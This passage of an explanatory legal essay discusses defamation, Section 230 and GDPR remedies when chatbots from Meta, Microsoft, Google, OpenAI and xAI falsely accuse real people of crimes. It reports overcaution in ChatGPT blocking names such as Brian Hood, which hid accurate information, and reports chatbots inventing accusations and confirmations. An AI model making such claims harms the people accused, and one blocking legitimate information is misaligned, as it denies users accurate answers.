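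A person falsely accused by a chatbot may have a stronger case if the false claims continue after they complain, because a company that has read the complaint can no longer say it didn't know. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck said that Meta's chatbot had falsely placed him at the January 6 attack on the Capitol, and that it kept making false claims about him after he told the company. He sued in April 2025, and Meta settled that August, so the case set no precedent.

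Bing made the same mistake as the Cornell sleuths in another case. Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued Microsoft because Bing had presented him and Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had pleaded guilty to a terrorism-related crime, as the same person. In 2024 a federal judge sent the dispute to private arbitration because of the terms of service, so the public may never learn who was right. Anyone who has an account with the AI company could face the same obstacle. But Mallinson could have been accused by Grok without ever having used it, and people who have never used a company's AI haven't agreed to its terms.

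Businesses may find it easier than individuals to prove their losses, because they can count lost contracts. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025, alleging that an AI Overview falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says customers canceled as a result.

### Does Section 230 cover generated text?

Section 230 protects a service from liability for information provided by "another" content provider, and it defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. Whether it protects a chatbot's operator therefore depends on whether the chatbot's answer counts as information from someone else.

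The argument that Section 230 doesn't cover AI-generated text is that no user wrote the sentence accusing Walters, and no website contained it. The law's original sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have both said that they didn't intend it to cover generative AI, and Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that text an AI composes might fall outside it. These remarks aren't legally binding. Through 2025, no federal appeals court had decided the question, and the Georgia ruling for OpenAI didn't rest on Section 230.

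The argument for protection is better than it first looks. Search engines have long shown short extracts from other people's pages, and courts have treated these extracts as protected. A chatbot that reports "users on X are accusing this man" does something similar. Everything a model writes also depends in some way on text by other people.

Courts already use a test that could separate the cases, which is whether the service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. If Grok copied an accusation from a post and attributed it to the post, the unlawful part came from the user. But if Grok falsely added that CNN had verified the accusation, the part most likely to persuade a reader came from Grok. Under this test the company would be responsible for invented confirmations and protected for faithful quotation, which seems about right. It is less clear how the test would apply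 to a summary that drops the word "allegedly".

Section 230 might protect a user who posts a screenshot of the chatbot's answer if the company is the content provider, because she is passing on information from another provider. But if she coaxed the chatbot into making the accusation, she is probably partly its author.

### Data protection and injunctions in Europe

European law offers a remedy that doesn't require proof of fault. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), personal data must be accurate, and people can demand that an organization correct or erase false data about them. They can also complain for free to a regulator, which can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

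Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third, and was serving 21 years in prison. The answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, which made it more frightening. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on his behalf. OpenAI said the answer came from a version of ChatGPT that didn't yet search the web.

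Correcting a false accusation in an AI model is technically difficult because the model has no separate record for each person that someone could edit, as a database does. Companies typically filter the output instead, which leaves the association in the model. Microsoft's Copilot described Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter, as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered. The false answers stopped after a complaint but later returned.

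German courts have also been quicker than American ones to hold a company responsible for its chatbot. In September 2025 a Hamburg court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI over a false statement by Grok about the funding of Campact, a campaigning organization. The court treated what Grok posted from its account on X as xAI's own statement. A preliminary injunction doesn't compensate the victim, but courts issue it within weeks and can fine the company if it repeats the claim.

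Amateurs in Europe also have duties under the GDPR. It exempts purely personal or household activity, but the EU's top court decided in 2003 that publishing other people's details on an open web page doesn't qualify. A European who posts a suspect's name and address may be breaking data protection law even if they named the right person, unless an exception such as the one for journalism applies. Regulators rarely pursue individuals for this. Since 2014, Europeans have also had the right to ask search engines to stop showing certain results for their names, which Americans don't have. This may be the most useful remedy for old accusations.

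### The case against broader liability

The leading American precedent for platform immunity came from a lawsuit by a man wrongly accused online. In April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone anonymously posted ads on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts mocking the victims. The ads gave the Seattle phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. At one point he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He told AOL about the posts, but new ones kept appearing. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 barred his suit against AOL, even though the company had known about the posts.

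The court's reasoning is still the best argument against making a platform liable as soon as someone complains. The platform would remove nearly anything that drew a complaint. Suppose leaving up a true post carries a 1% chance of losing $100,000. The expected cost is $1,000, and the post earns the platform perhaps a few cents, so the platform will delete it without investigating. Anyone who wanted to hide something could then do so by complaining.

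People with lawyers would be best placed to use such a rule, and it would have been available to Jeffrey Epstein. In the Cornell case, one defendant asked for a gag order, saying it would limit threats and doxing, but the judge refused and called the request a "side show". Such a rule would also put pressure on witnesses. A man who posted about a suspicious gray Nissan he had seen near Brown University might well not have done so if its driver could sue him for being wrong.

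Liability could also lead AI companies to suppress accurate information. After a few people complained about false statements, ChatGPT for a time refused to produce certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom it had described as guilty in a bribery scandal he had helped to expose. Blocking the name stopped the false claim, but it also stopped users from learning that he was the whistleblower, and it affected everyone else called Brian Hood. A cautious company could block the name of every politician who could afford to sue.

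These objections are strong against making platforms or ordinary users liable for honest mistakes. They are weaker against a narrow rule that makes a company liable for false statements its own model keeps making about a private person after that person has reported them. Such a rule would not remove any user's posts, and the company could check the claim against the sources its chatbot cited. Some people would still complain about true answers they dislike, and a company would be tempted to give in to every complaint. Requiring complainants to swear that the claim is false might discourage some of these complaints, because lying under oath would be a crime.

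None of this would have done much to help the people who share a name with one of the Cornell accused. Their accusers were mostly individuals sending private messages, and no company's software is known to have been involved, so the remedy depends on police being willing to trace threatening texts.
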